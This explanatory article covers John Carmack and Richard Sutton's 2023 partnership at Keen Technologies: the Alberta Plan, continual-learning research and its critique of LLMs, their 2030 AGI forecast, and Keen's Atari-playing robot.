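# John Carmack and Richard Sutton's 2023 Edmonton announcement on building artificial general intelligence

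## The September 2023 event in Edmonton and the people behind it

On 25 September 2023, John Carmack and Richard Sutton announced in Edmonton, Canada, that they would work together on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the wide range of things people can. Carmack is the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Sutton was joining Keen Technologies, a five-person start-up that Carmack had founded the year before. They hoped to have a prototype by 2030 that showed the first "signs of life" of general intelligence. Sutton left Keen in July 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

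The announcement took place at the headquarters of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a non-profit research institute where Sutton was chief scientific adviser. Amii said in a press release that day, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), that he would keep that post, his professorship and his nationally funded research chair.

Most of the AI the public had encountered by then differed from the kind Sutton studied. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier, runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for any input. Developers ordinarily fix the weights before they release the model, so it does not keep learning from its users.

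An agent, as Sutton and his colleagues use the word, receives observations, takes actions and pursues a goal over time. A simple example is a program playing an Atari game, which observes the images on the screen and acts by moving the joystick. In reinforcement learning, the goal takes the form of a reward, a numerical signal of success, which here could be the score. Nobody shows the program the right move, so it has to try things, see how the score changes, and adjust.

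### The evening at Amii and the Upper Bound conference

In its listing, *Fireside Chat* (2023), Amii had advertised that evening's event as a free 45-minute conversation at 5 pm between Carmack and Michael Bowling, an Alberta professor whose group built the first program to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker. The topics were games, open source, virtual reality, rockets and the future of AI. Amii did not mention Sutton or a partnership in the listing. The tickets ran out, and Amii offered a live stream.

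In *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry 'groupthink'* (2023), Jesse Snyder of the Canadian business outlet The Logic reported that the partnership was announced at the same address on the same evening. The chat and the announcement therefore probably had the same audience, though neither Amii nor Snyder said which came first. A photograph of the announcement in Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* shows Carmack at the lectern and Sutton next to him in an Amii sweater.

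Amii posted a video of the announcement on 5 October as *Special Announcement* (2023), with no transcript on the page. The available quotations come from reporters. Snyder interviewed both men on the day of the announcement, and Taproot, a local news outlet, quoted what they told the audience. Rob Thubron's article for the technology site TechSpot, *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, quotes Carmack from the video via a report in The Register.

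That last route is the least reliable, and on one point the accounts contradict each other. Thubron wrote that Sutton considered AGI infeasible with current coding techniques. TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized*, based on the same Register report, said Sutton called it feasible with current technology. Neither quoted Sutton on this point, so neither version is safe to attribute to him.

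The September announcement was separate from Upper Bound, Amii's annual AI conference, although many of the same people appeared at both. The 2023 conference ran from 23 to 26 May. Amii (2023) named four keynote speakers in advance: Sutton, Amii's chief executive Cam Linke, Peter Stone of Sony AI, and the Amii researcher Marlos Machado. Carmack was not among them. Sutton gave the final keynote on 26 May and also presented the Alberta Plan, a research programme, in a session with his co-authors Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. Amii linked to a recording of that session at the foot of its September press release, which could lead readers to confuse the two events.

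No known record shows that Carmack attended Upper Bound 2023 or held a joint session there with Sutton. Carmack spoke at Upper Bound in May 2025, when he described a robot that plays a real Atari console using a camera and a mechanical joystick. Amii posted the talk as *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). Sutton spoke at the 2025 conference in a separate session.

### John Carmack

In an interview excerpted in Thurrott's *John Carmack interview about AGI*, Carmack called AGI the "fourth major phase" of his career. The first was games. He co-founded id Software in 1991 and was lead programmer on *Wolfenstein 3D*, *Doom* and *Quake*, which established the first-person shooter, a genre in which the player sees through the character's eyes. Much of his reputation comes from making slow home computers do things they seemed unable to do. One technique he brought to games was binary space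 partitioning, which sorts a scene's surfaces in advance so the computer can quickly work out which ones hide others.

This work is indirectly connected to AI because three-dimensional games created a market for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once and later proved well suited to training neural networks. Thubron reported that Carmack has traced the present state of AI back to *Quake* for this reason, while crediting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with seeing what else the chips could do.

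Alongside his software work, Carmack ran Armadillo Aerospace, which built reusable rockets, from 2000 to 2013. He closed the company when it failed to gain traction. In Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*, he spoke of what he had since learned from Elon Musk, who had always been "all-in" on his ventures. Carmack worked on the prototype of the Oculus Rift virtual reality headset in 2012 and became chief technology officer of Oculus, which Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2014.

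Carmack moved towards AI gradually. He told Dallas Innovates that he had read some of the classic AI books as a teenager but had only "a technical bystander's understanding" of the field while he worked on games, rockets and headsets. The machine-learning results of the 2010s persuaded him to look more closely. In 2019 he cut back to a consulting role at Oculus and announced that he was going to work on AGI. In a post that Simon Willison has reproduced, he wrote that he had wondered how he would cope with a problem whose solution was not in sight, and wanted to try one "before I get too old".

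Carmack started Keen Technologies in 2022 and announced a first funding round of US$20 million that August. The investors included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, Shopify co-founder Tobi Lütke, chip designer Jim Keller and the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Carmack was still consulting for Meta then. He resigned in December, later complaining of the company's bureaucracy and inefficiency, and wrote, "I am all in on building AGI at Keen Technologies now."

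*John Carmack's Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence*, Dallas Innovates' article on the Edmonton announcement, dates Carmack's resignation to December 2021, a year too early. The same outlet had already printed his resignation message, dated 16 December 2022, in an update to *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022).

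### Richard Sutton

Sutton's best-known contribution is temporal-difference learning, a method for learning to predict. Suppose a program playing a board game estimates its chance of winning after every move. It could wait for the end of the game and then correct all its estimates in the light of the result. With Sutton's method it corrects each estimate one step later, using the next estimate as a stand-in for the result. In symbols:

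*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the estimate for the present situation, *V*(*s*′) is the estimate for the next one, and *r* is any reward that arrives in between. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. If the program estimates its chance of winning at 60 per cent, and at 50 per cent after the next move, then with no reward in between, no discounting and a step size of 0.1, it lowers the earlier estimate to 59 per cent while the game is still going on. Learning before the final result is known makes the method attractive to people who want a machine to learn all the time, since most of life is not divided into games with a final score.

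Sutton also developed actor-critic methods, in which one part of the program (the actor) chooses what to do and another (the critic) predicts how much reward lies ahead. The program uses the errors in the critic's predictions to improve the actor. Sutton and Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor, wrote *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook. They shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The award was announced in March 2025, so Sutton was eminent in his field but not yet a laureate when Carmack introduced him in Edmonton.

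The most persuasive demonstration of reinforcement learning was AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. A team at Google's subsidiary DeepMind built it, but the team's leader, David Silver, had earned his doctorate under Sutton at Alberta, and AlphaGo's learning methods drew substantially on Sutton's work. Snyder credited Sutton and other Alberta researchers with the program's success, which overstates their role.

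Sutton joined DeepMind in 2017, when he, Bowling and Pilarski founded its Edmonton office. Google's parent company closed the office in early 2023, and Sutton left. Google was then putting more and more of its effort into large language models, which Snyder thought was part of the reason Sutton left.

Sutton first responded to the closure with a non-profit, OpenMind Research, which he announced in his May keynote at Upper Bound. It would be a network of donor-funded researchers who would carry out the Alberta Plan and publish their results openly instead of treating them as property. In the same talk, he distinguished "Agent AI", which learns from experience and adapts, from "Tool AI", which for him included ChatGPT and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) quotes him as saying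 that such tools are "powerful when used by a person". He added that they would not turn into agents by chance.

He stayed with the non-profit, OpenMind, when he joined Keen. In November 2023 he received $4.8 million from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Amii aims for more "collisions" at Upper Bound*. From that autumn he pursued much the same research goals through both OpenMind, which promised to give its findings away, and Keen, a private company with investors. Amii did not mention OpenMind in the September press release or explain how OpenMind and Keen would divide the work.

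### Why they joined forces

Both men had recently left large technology companies, and both thought AI research had become too uniform. Snyder reported that they wanted Keen to push back against "groupthink". Sutton complained of "copycatting" by investors and rival companies, who had rushed to build chatbots like ChatGPT after it succeeded. "I do think of myself a little bit as a rebel," he told Snyder. Carmack said in Amii's release that AI had plenty of money, computing power and data but was "still dominated by fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs". He placed Sutton and himself "somewhat outside the mainstream" and named agency and "the temporal" as their shared themes. He seems to have meant systems that pursue goals and learn from events as they happen, instead of from a fixed set of examples.

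"Somewhat" is accurate because reinforcement learning was already fairly common in 2023. OpenAI had used a form of it, with rewards based on human ratings, to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. The unusual part was making an agent's own experience the foundation, whereas the big laboratories used reinforcement learning to refine a model that had already learned from text.

Carmack had learned much of what he knew about AI from Sutton's work and called the chance to work with him "an unexpected delight". Sutton called Carmack one of the world's greatest systems engineers. At Keen, Sutton was to lead research into the principles of intelligence and how a machine could learn it.

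Sutton told the audience that other companies had thousands of technical staff and were spending billions of dollars, and that it was "audacious of us to think we can compete with them". He still said that Keen could compete, "or at least we can make a contribution". By Thubron's figure, Microsoft alone had already put more than US$13 billion into OpenAI, about 650 times what Keen had raised.

If AGI mainly requires bigger models and more computing power, a team of that size with US$20 million had almost no chance. If it requires a few ideas that nobody has had yet, a handful of people might find them, and a company busy scaling up a product might not look for them. Carmack was betting on ideas. He admitted to Snyder that "we don't even have line of sight" to a solution, and that researchers could not yet list the problems they had to solve. He still had reason to think those problems were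 tractable, and did not believe they required "some inhuman level of insight". In the announcement video he went further and said that he and his colleagues felt "there is not that much left to do". That is hard to reconcile with his admission to Snyder, since it is difficult to know that few problems remain before anyone can list them. He offered both remarks as a judgement about what to bet on, and he expected future textbooks on AGI to have a chapter on Keen.

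Carmack and Sutton said that they would concentrate on learning and leave products aside, but Carmack also saw a possible financial reward. "I am unashamedly a capitalist," he told the audience, according to Taproot Edmonton, adding that the work "could make me a trillionaire, if everything goes well".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about the news in his newsletter, *Import AI 342* (2023). He took it as a sign that AGI, "a much-derided concept" a few years earlier, was now attracting some of the world's most accomplished people. Clark thought the pair had joined up because they believed they had "a specific path to building AGI". Carmack claimed less than that for himself that day, but Sutton had published a twelve-step programme, the Alberta Plan, in 2022.

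## The research plan: machines that learn from experience

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski set out the work they wanted to do over the next five to ten years. They wanted to build an agent that runs for a long time in a world far more complex than itself and learns to predict and control the signals it receives. They left immediate applications aside and called the plan provisional.

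Their approach departed from most AI research of the time. The agent has to learn from ordinary experience, meaning its own observations, actions and rewards, without special training sets or help from people. It also has to treat every moment alike, which Sutton and colleagues call temporal uniformity. If the agent learns or plans at all, it does so at every step, rather than stopping after a training period.

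The distrust of human help goes back to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay Sutton published in 2019. He argued that AI researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, but that general methods that improve as computers get faster, chiefly search and learning, did better in the long run. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton said the lesson did not rule out elaborate algorithms as long as they "scale with computation".

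### The four parts of the agent

Suppose the agent controls a cleaning robot. No single camera image shows the whole house, so the agent's perception component combines the latest image with what came before into a summary of the current situation, called the state. A policy turns the state into an action, such as a left turn. A value function estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the agent uses those estimates to improve the policy. A transition model predicts the state and reward that would follow from an action, so the agent can compare going into the kitchen with staying in the hall before acting.

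Using the model in this way is planning. It takes time, so it runs in the background, while the other three components have to finish their work at every time step. Carmack made a similar point in Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for his 2025 talk at Upper Bound, under the heading "Reality is not a turn based game". In most reinforcement learning research, the simulated world pauses until the agent chooses a move. He wanted a world that keeps going whether or not the agent is ready.

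Sutton and colleagues thought perception was the least understood part of the agent. Researchers could design it by hand, for example by giving an Atari-playing agent the last four frames of the game, but they had no good general way for an agent to learn its own. In slides from three years later, Carmack called stacks of frames "unfortunately effective for Atari".

### Learning at every step

The value function can learn by Sutton's temporal-difference rule, which moves each estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The earlier board-game example had no intermediate rewards or discounting, but a robot would normally have both. Suppose a robot values its current state at 2, then moves, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state it values at 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the earlier state now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the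 estimate was 1.7 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the robot corrects a tenth of the error and raises the estimate from 2 to 2.17.

The robot computed its target of 3.7 from the reward and its next estimate. It didn't need anyone to label the data, unlike a network learning to recognise cats from pictures. The reward and the next estimate both arrive one step later, so the robot can make the correction at once and discard the data, without a separate training phase.

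The weakness is that the 3 was itself a guess, so the robot is partly correcting one guess with another. As long as the robot keeps acting, new rewards expose bad guesses. If it learns only from old recordings, errors can compound. Carmack warns in his slides that this kind of learning "can bootstrap into a coherent fantasy untested by reality".

The rule also works for signals other than reward. If a bump sensor's reading replaces the reward, the same arithmetic gives a prediction of how many bumps lie ahead. Sutton and colleagues call such a prediction a generalized value function, and want agents to learn many of them.

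### Twelve steps towards a prototype

In Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'*, Sutton described the plan as a retreat. He wanted to isolate each problem in the simplest setting where it arises, solve it there, and only then combine the solutions.

| Group | Steps | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | 1, 2 | Keep learning as the data change, first with given features and then with new ones |
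| Prediction | 3, 5 | Predict rewards and other signals in real time |
| Control | 4, 6 | Choose actions, including in tasks that never end |
| Planning | 7, 9 | Plan with a model, and choose what to plan about |
| Prototype-AI | 8, 10, 11 | Combine the parts into complete agents |
| Prototype-IA | 12 | Use an agent to amplify the intelligence of a person or another agent |

A feature is a quantity that the system computes from its input and uses in its predictions, such as whether there is a wall ahead. In step 1, the features are fixed and the right answer changes gradually over time. Standard methods use a single step size, which an expert has to tune. Sutton and colleagues want the system to learn a separate step size for every weight, so that the weights on useful features adjust quickly and the rest hardly change. In step 2, the system has to create its own features, test them and replace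 the poor ones.

The first complete agent comes at step 8. It can plan only one small action at a time, and Sutton and colleagues expected it to be "weak and limited in many ways". At step 10, the agent takes its most useful features, such as being at the front door, and sets itself the task of bringing each one about. It learns a way of behaving that gets it there and a rule for when to stop, which together are called an option. It then learns what usually follows from the option, and can plan in terms of going to the door instead of thousands of wheel movements. At step 11, in a design named Oak, the agent keeps checking which features and options help its planning and replaces those that do not. Sutton reused the name for Oak Lab, the company he and Javed founded after leaving Keen.

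Amii said in September 2023 that Carmack and Sutton were working towards "a genuine AI prototype by 2030". The phrase probably comes from the plan, which lists its twelve steps under the heading "Roadmap to an AI Prototype". Amii's press release also linked Sutton's work at Keen to the plan, and 2030 falls within the plan's timeframe of five to ten years from 2022. But neither man is known to have confirmed the connection, and an engineer might well say "prototype" without having the plan in mind. If the phrase does come from the plan, the 2030 goal was more modest than it sounds, because a Prototype-AI is a complete agent whose parts all learn together but which could still be far less capable than a person.

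### Why an agent would need to keep learning

Sutton and Javed's case for continual learning starts from the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented in an Amii seminar in March 2023, six months before the announcement. In outline, the argument runs:

1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it.
2. No agent can therefore store the right response to every situation, so it has to approximate.
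3. The best approximation depends on the part of the world the agent is in, and that changes.
4. An agent that keeps adjusting its approximations will do better than one that stops.
5. A neural network's approximations are in its weights, so fixed weights cannot suffice.

The claim about complexity is easy to accept for the present. Sutton's simplest argument for it is that the world contains other agents, and Javed added that two equally large systems could never fully model each other. Faster computers may not help, because everyone else has them too, which makes the world more complicated. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this view with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large networks trained on different data are converging on the same picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in good enough simulations might need little further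 learning in the real world.

Javed and Sutton's written definition covers only "many decision-making problems", whereas in the Sequoia Capital interview Javed called the world "infinitely big". The cautious version is more plausible, but it allows that a fixed approximation may be good enough for some valuable jobs. Research in the field also does not settle how much an agent gains by continuing to learn forever. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes building test environments in which the best agent of limited size never stops learning. That is a sensible way to study the problem, but it assumes that continual learning is best.

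The last step is the weakest, because an agent that needs to keep adapting could store what it learns in a memory instead of changing its weights.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Leaving learning switched on is no use if the network gradually gets worse at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, found that this happens to ordinary networks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

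The researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a series of 2,000 small tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 600 pictures of each, going through them 250 times, and then classified 100 new pictures of each. The same network then moved on to another pair. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score would mean the network was losing its ability to learn. The researchers repeated the series 30 times for each setting.

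The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were doing about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and just adds up weighted pixel values. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a fall from 89 to 77 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The networks were losing their ability to learn anything new. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns.

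The reason seems to be a loss of variety. A network starts with random weights, which give it many different features to build on. As training continued, many units stopped responding or came to duplicate one another.

The remedy, continual backpropagation, restores some of the variety. Like ordinary backpropagation, it calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. It also tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer, and occasionally restarts one of the least useful units with new random input weights. The restarted unit's output weights begin at zero so that it does not disturb what the network has already learned, and the algorithm does not restart it again until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm restarted about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. On the ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation outperformed every other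 method the researchers tried and showed no sign of the decline.

Dohare and colleagues concluded that only methods that keep injecting variety can maintain plasticity indefinitely, but their ImageNet results do not quite support the "only". L2 regularization, a standard technique that keeps weights small and adds no randomness, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It was less effective when a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the robot's surroundings never changed. L2 regularization reduced the damage but left the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking. Combining it with continual backpropagation worked better.

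The researchers did not test LLMs, because a systematic study would have cost too much. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, bigger networks lost less plasticity, though even the biggest lost some. LLMs are far bigger than any of these networks, so while the study is good evidence that standard training methods have a weakness, it is much weaker evidence of how badly that weakness would affect an LLM.

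Continual backpropagation also does not solve forgetting by itself. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting was "totally curable" if every weight had its own step size, as in step 1 of the plan. Most weights would then barely change when a new example arrived. He had not yet combined the two methods successfully, but hoped to do so "in the next couple years".

### The objection to large language models

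Carmack wrote in his slides, "LLMs can know everything without learning anything," and on the next line, "Learn from experience, not an IID blender." IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", and the blender refers to shuffling training examples so that their order carries no information. An agent's experience comes in order, and its actions affect what it sees next. Both lines are under the heading "Where I thought I was going", so they describe the view Carmack started with at Keen. His list of missteps on the next slide does not include avoiding LLMs.

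Sutton's main objection to LLMs was that they stop learning after training. "The weights never change," he told Sequoia Capital, and he thought it weird to expect PhD-level expertise from such a system. He called LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he put at 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence, though he didn't explain how that could be measured. He considered them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they succeeded by using enormous amounts of computing power but depend on a limited supply of human-written text.

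AI companies have tried to get around that shortage by generating synthetic data. Sutton called this "a big mistake", because a program that generates data can represent only a tiny part of the world. Javed objected that people still have to decide which data are good. If nobody knows how to make a drone fly by echolocation, nobody knows what data to generate for it, but the drone could learn from its own flights. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers have to keep correcting those simulations against the real world, and that he would rather have the agent build and correct its own.

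This argument is weaker where a computer can check the answers. Developers now train LLMs by reinforcement learning on mathematical and programming problems, rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic test. People still choose the problems and build the tests, but the model learns from the results of its own attempts, which is close to what Sutton means by experience. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned from games it played against itself, and Sutton told the same interviewers that its success had made him feel vindicated.

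An LLM with fixed weights can still learn a new notation or a user's preferences from the text of a conversation, and many products store notes for later conversations. Javed accepted that context changes a model's state, but wanted the weights to change as well. He also conceded that the coding company Cursor already updates the weights of some models with data from its users, but complained that it pools the data from many people, so nobody can teach a personal copy something specific.

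### What the Riemann proof changes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's LLM. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checking programs had accepted it, and two others had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

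Sutton had argued in June that generative AI could not make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He said discovery means producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. A generative model produces plenty of variations but cannot evaluate them by itself.

The proof does not refute Sutton's claim, because he was talking about models that do not evaluate their own output. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can provide that evaluation. Sutton named AlphaProof, a mathematical system that uses formal checking, and the programming tool Claude Code among those already "capable of true creativity and true discovery". But because his claim excludes systems whose output is evaluated, it has little bearing on the leading systems of 2026, which developers routinely combine with tools and tests.

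Alpöge also supplied some of the evaluation. In the statement quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he said he had chosen two ideas to combine and "guided us to the right situation", after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, wrote that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that a true AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it over several months. That is fair for this proof, but some AI mathematics needs less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s comparison with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

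Lean can check a finished step, but not whether an unfinished idea is worth another week of work. If Claude took the lead near the end, as Alpöge described, it probably made some of those judgements itself. If its weights stayed fixed throughout the project, as they normally do in use, then a system that had stopped learning in Sutton's sense did work well beyond PhD level. His doubt about expertise without further learning looks wrong, at least for mathematics.

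The objection is stronger outside fields like mathematics. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that mathematics resembles Go, because the rules are known and the system does not have to discover how its world works. He said the missing ability was learning a model of an unfamiliar world and then planning with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said the methods behind the proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Running a household or a business offers few definite tests, and the results of a decision can take months to appear. An assistant doing such work would have to learn lasting lessons from a single stream of events, and it is not yet clear how far notes and long conversations can replace changes to the model's weights.

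In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that LLMs might serve as a foundation for machines that learn from experience. In Patel's strongest version of Sutton's case, continual learning would need a new architecture and would make the present approach obsolete. Javed was less categorical the following year. Asked whether Oak Lab's algorithms could help LLMs learn continually, he said "absolutely", though developers would have to train a new model from scratch so that it learned how to learn while it acquired its knowledge.

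## The 2030 forecast and what has happened since

Amii said in its press release that Carmack and Sutton wanted a prototype by 2030, "including establishing, advancing and documenting AGI signs of life". Amii did not define signs of life, but Carmack had done so that February in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, where he described a being running on computers "that most people recognize as intelligent and conscious", roughly at a human level. He said it might not have much economic effect at first. He put the chance of this happening by 2030 at perhaps 60 per cent, up from 50 per cent three or four years earlier, and the chance by 2050 at 95 per cent.

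Later in the interview, Carmack set a lower bar. He said the important moment would come with the equivalent of a toddler, a conscious creature that people could teach even though "it can't even do multiplication". Engineers and developmental psychologists could then study it and work out the rest, he said. On the day of the announcement, he told Snyder that Keen loosely aimed for a prototype with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child by around 2030. Sutton was more cautious, telling Snyder that Keen intended to develop fundamental algorithms that could feed into an artificially intelligent program by that date.

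In the announcement video, Carmack also said that "something really big and important" would be publicly visible in "six, seven, eight years", as Thubron quoted him. That means between 2029 and 2031.

The 60 per cent forecast was for the whole field, while the prototype was a goal for Keen. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that it would be "incredibly hubristic" to expect to reach AGI before OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. He gave himself "a couple percent chance", and thought that was still a good bet because AGI would be worth trillions of dollars. Two per cent of one trillion dollars is $20 billion, a thousand times what Keen had raised.

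His figures were rough. In the same interview he called it "very likely" that AGI would arrive in the 2030s, which is hard to reconcile with a 60 per cent chance by 2030 unless he meant a later stage than signs of life.

### How the press reported it

Several outlets dropped these distinctions. Taproot Edmonton said in its headline that the two men would create AGI by 2030, though its article quoted the phrase "genuine AI prototype". TweakTown wrote that AGI would be "fully realized in 2030". In a profile published alongside its interview, Dallas Innovates wrote that "the effort" had a 60 per cent chance of initial success by 2030, which reads as if Carmack had given his own company those odds. Futurism reported that he believed humanity was "on the cusp" of AGI.

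Thubron and TweakTown also disagreed on whether Sutton thought current techniques were good enough. Sutton's later statements fit Thubron's version better, since by 2026 he was calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". But that year he also told Sequoia Capital that his goal was within reach because computers had become so fast. If he said in 2023 that the hardware was nearly adequate but the methods were not, a reporter could have summarised that either way.

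### Why 2030?

Carmack gave Dallas Innovates three reasons for optimism: sufficient hardware was coming, the program would be short, and only a few ideas were missing.

On hardware, he compared the brain's connections, which may number 100 trillion, with the 160 billion parameters he attributed to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. By that comparison, computers fell short by a factor of about 500. He thought the true gap was much smaller, because brains are slow and sloppy and do many things that intelligence does not need, so he expected sufficient hardware to be commonly available within a decade. This is plausible, but a decade from that interview ends in 2033, and nobody knows how much computation a toddler-like agent would need.

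Carmack expected the program for AGI to be a few tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million. His evidence was that all of a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and the part that specifies the brain perhaps 40 megabytes. But 40 megabytes of program text, at 40 characters a line, is a million lines. Carmack said that DNA is "not tightly coded", but it would have to be very loosely coded to fit his estimate. The better evidence is that the core logic of systems like GPT-3 takes only thousands of lines, though a short program could still be very hard to find. If Carmack is right about the length of the code, a small team has a chance of building AGI, but we can't use the length to predict when it will succeed.

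The date therefore depends mostly on when the missing ideas are found. Carmack thought "a half-dozen more insights" would be enough, because the breakthroughs of the previous decade had been relatively simple. But their simplicity in hindsight is a poor guide to how long the next ones will take. For example, Sutton's method for giving each input its own step size dates from 1992, and he was still adapting it to neural networks in 2026. Carmack's estimate was an experienced engineer's hunch, and he admitted that the route was "murky and cloudy".

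### Keen's return to Atari

By May 2025 Keen had six researchers: Carmack, Sutton, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed, Gloria Kennickell and Lucas Nestler. In his slides for Upper Bound that month, published by Keen Technologies, Carmack said he had expected to work on virtual environments, games and video. He listed the missteps since then: he had worked at too low a level, spent time on the Sega Master System (a 1980s games console), taken up video too early and "avoided larger experiments too long". In 2023 he had told Dallas Innovates that he wanted to find his six insights before wasting $100 million of someone's money on scale, so the last misstep suggests he had been too cautious.

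Keen then settled on Atari games, an odd choice for a company looking for new ideas. The Notes by Lex post *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* described this as revisiting "a seemingly largely solved problem". DeepMind's programs played some Atari games at a human level in 2013, and nearly all of them by 2020.

Carmack accepted that programs could get good scores on most of the games "given enough time". He was interested in what the programs still could not do, such as learning quickly from a single stream of experience. The long history of research on the games gave him results to compare against. He avoided newer games such as *Minecraft* partly because researchers are tempted to read the game's internal data instead of looking at the screen.

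### The Atari robot

Carmack called the robot "kind of a stunt", but it tested whether methods developed in simulation would work on real equipment. A camera films the game, a computer chooses one of 18 actions, and three small motors move an ordinary Atari joystick. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) described the finished design, which costs under $1,000 to build. They also released the code and building instructions, as Carmack had promised in 2025.

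The first difficulty was delay. Javed and colleagues measured about 165 milliseconds between an image appearing on the screen and the joystick responding, excluding the time a neural network needs to choose an action. That is close to a human reaction time, and about ten frames of a game running at 60 frames a second. In a simulator, an action normally takes effect at once, but by the time the result of one command appears, the robot has usually sent others and can easily attribute the result to the wrong one.

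Carmack's slides reported that temporal-difference learning tolerated the delay, but the agents that did best in simulation performed poorly when he added the delay. He wanted a robust fix instead of a simulator with a matching delay. In the 2026 version, the network receives the picture and a running summary of its recent actions, which should help it account for commands that have not yet taken effect.

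Noise in the picture was a smaller problem. The networks coped with a wide range of distortions, although Carmack did not yet know how well they would handle a change of lighting. The joystick caused more trouble. As it moved between positions, it could trigger an action the agent had not chosen. The joystick and motors also wore out. The team fitted metal gears, made the movements smoother, and added a "reflex" that briefly cuts a motor's power when it draws too much current.

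Carmack described reading the score as "Surprisingly, the trickiest part!" Recognising digits is one of the oldest successes of neural networks, but every Atari game displays its score differently, and a misread score gives the agent a false reward. Keen avoided this problem by replacing the console with a small computer that runs the same games and displays black-and-white markers beside the picture. One marker shows whether the latest reward is 1, −1 or 0. Another changes whenever a new reward arrives, so the agent can count both rewards when two arrive in quick succession.

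That was sensible engineering, but it removed the problem instead of solving it. A household robot would have no markers showing how well it was doing. Carmack also noted in his slides that frequent rewards are the exception in human tasks. People often don't look at the score until the game is over.

### What the robot learned

Javed and colleagues ran their agent on six games: *Pong*, *Seaquest*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Assault*, *Asterix* and *Kangaroo*. They ran it at least four times on each game, for five and a half hours each time. The agent improved at all six games, and nobody had to intervene during the total of about 145 hours. The researchers measured average reward, so the results are evidence of reliable learning but not of human-level play.

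After six hours of learning, the researchers tested each agent on its own robot and on a second robot built to the same design. The agents did worse on the second robot in every game. In *Pong*, the agent moved the paddle towards the ball but kept missing narrowly. In two games, the researchers let the agent keep learning on the second robot, and its performance improved.

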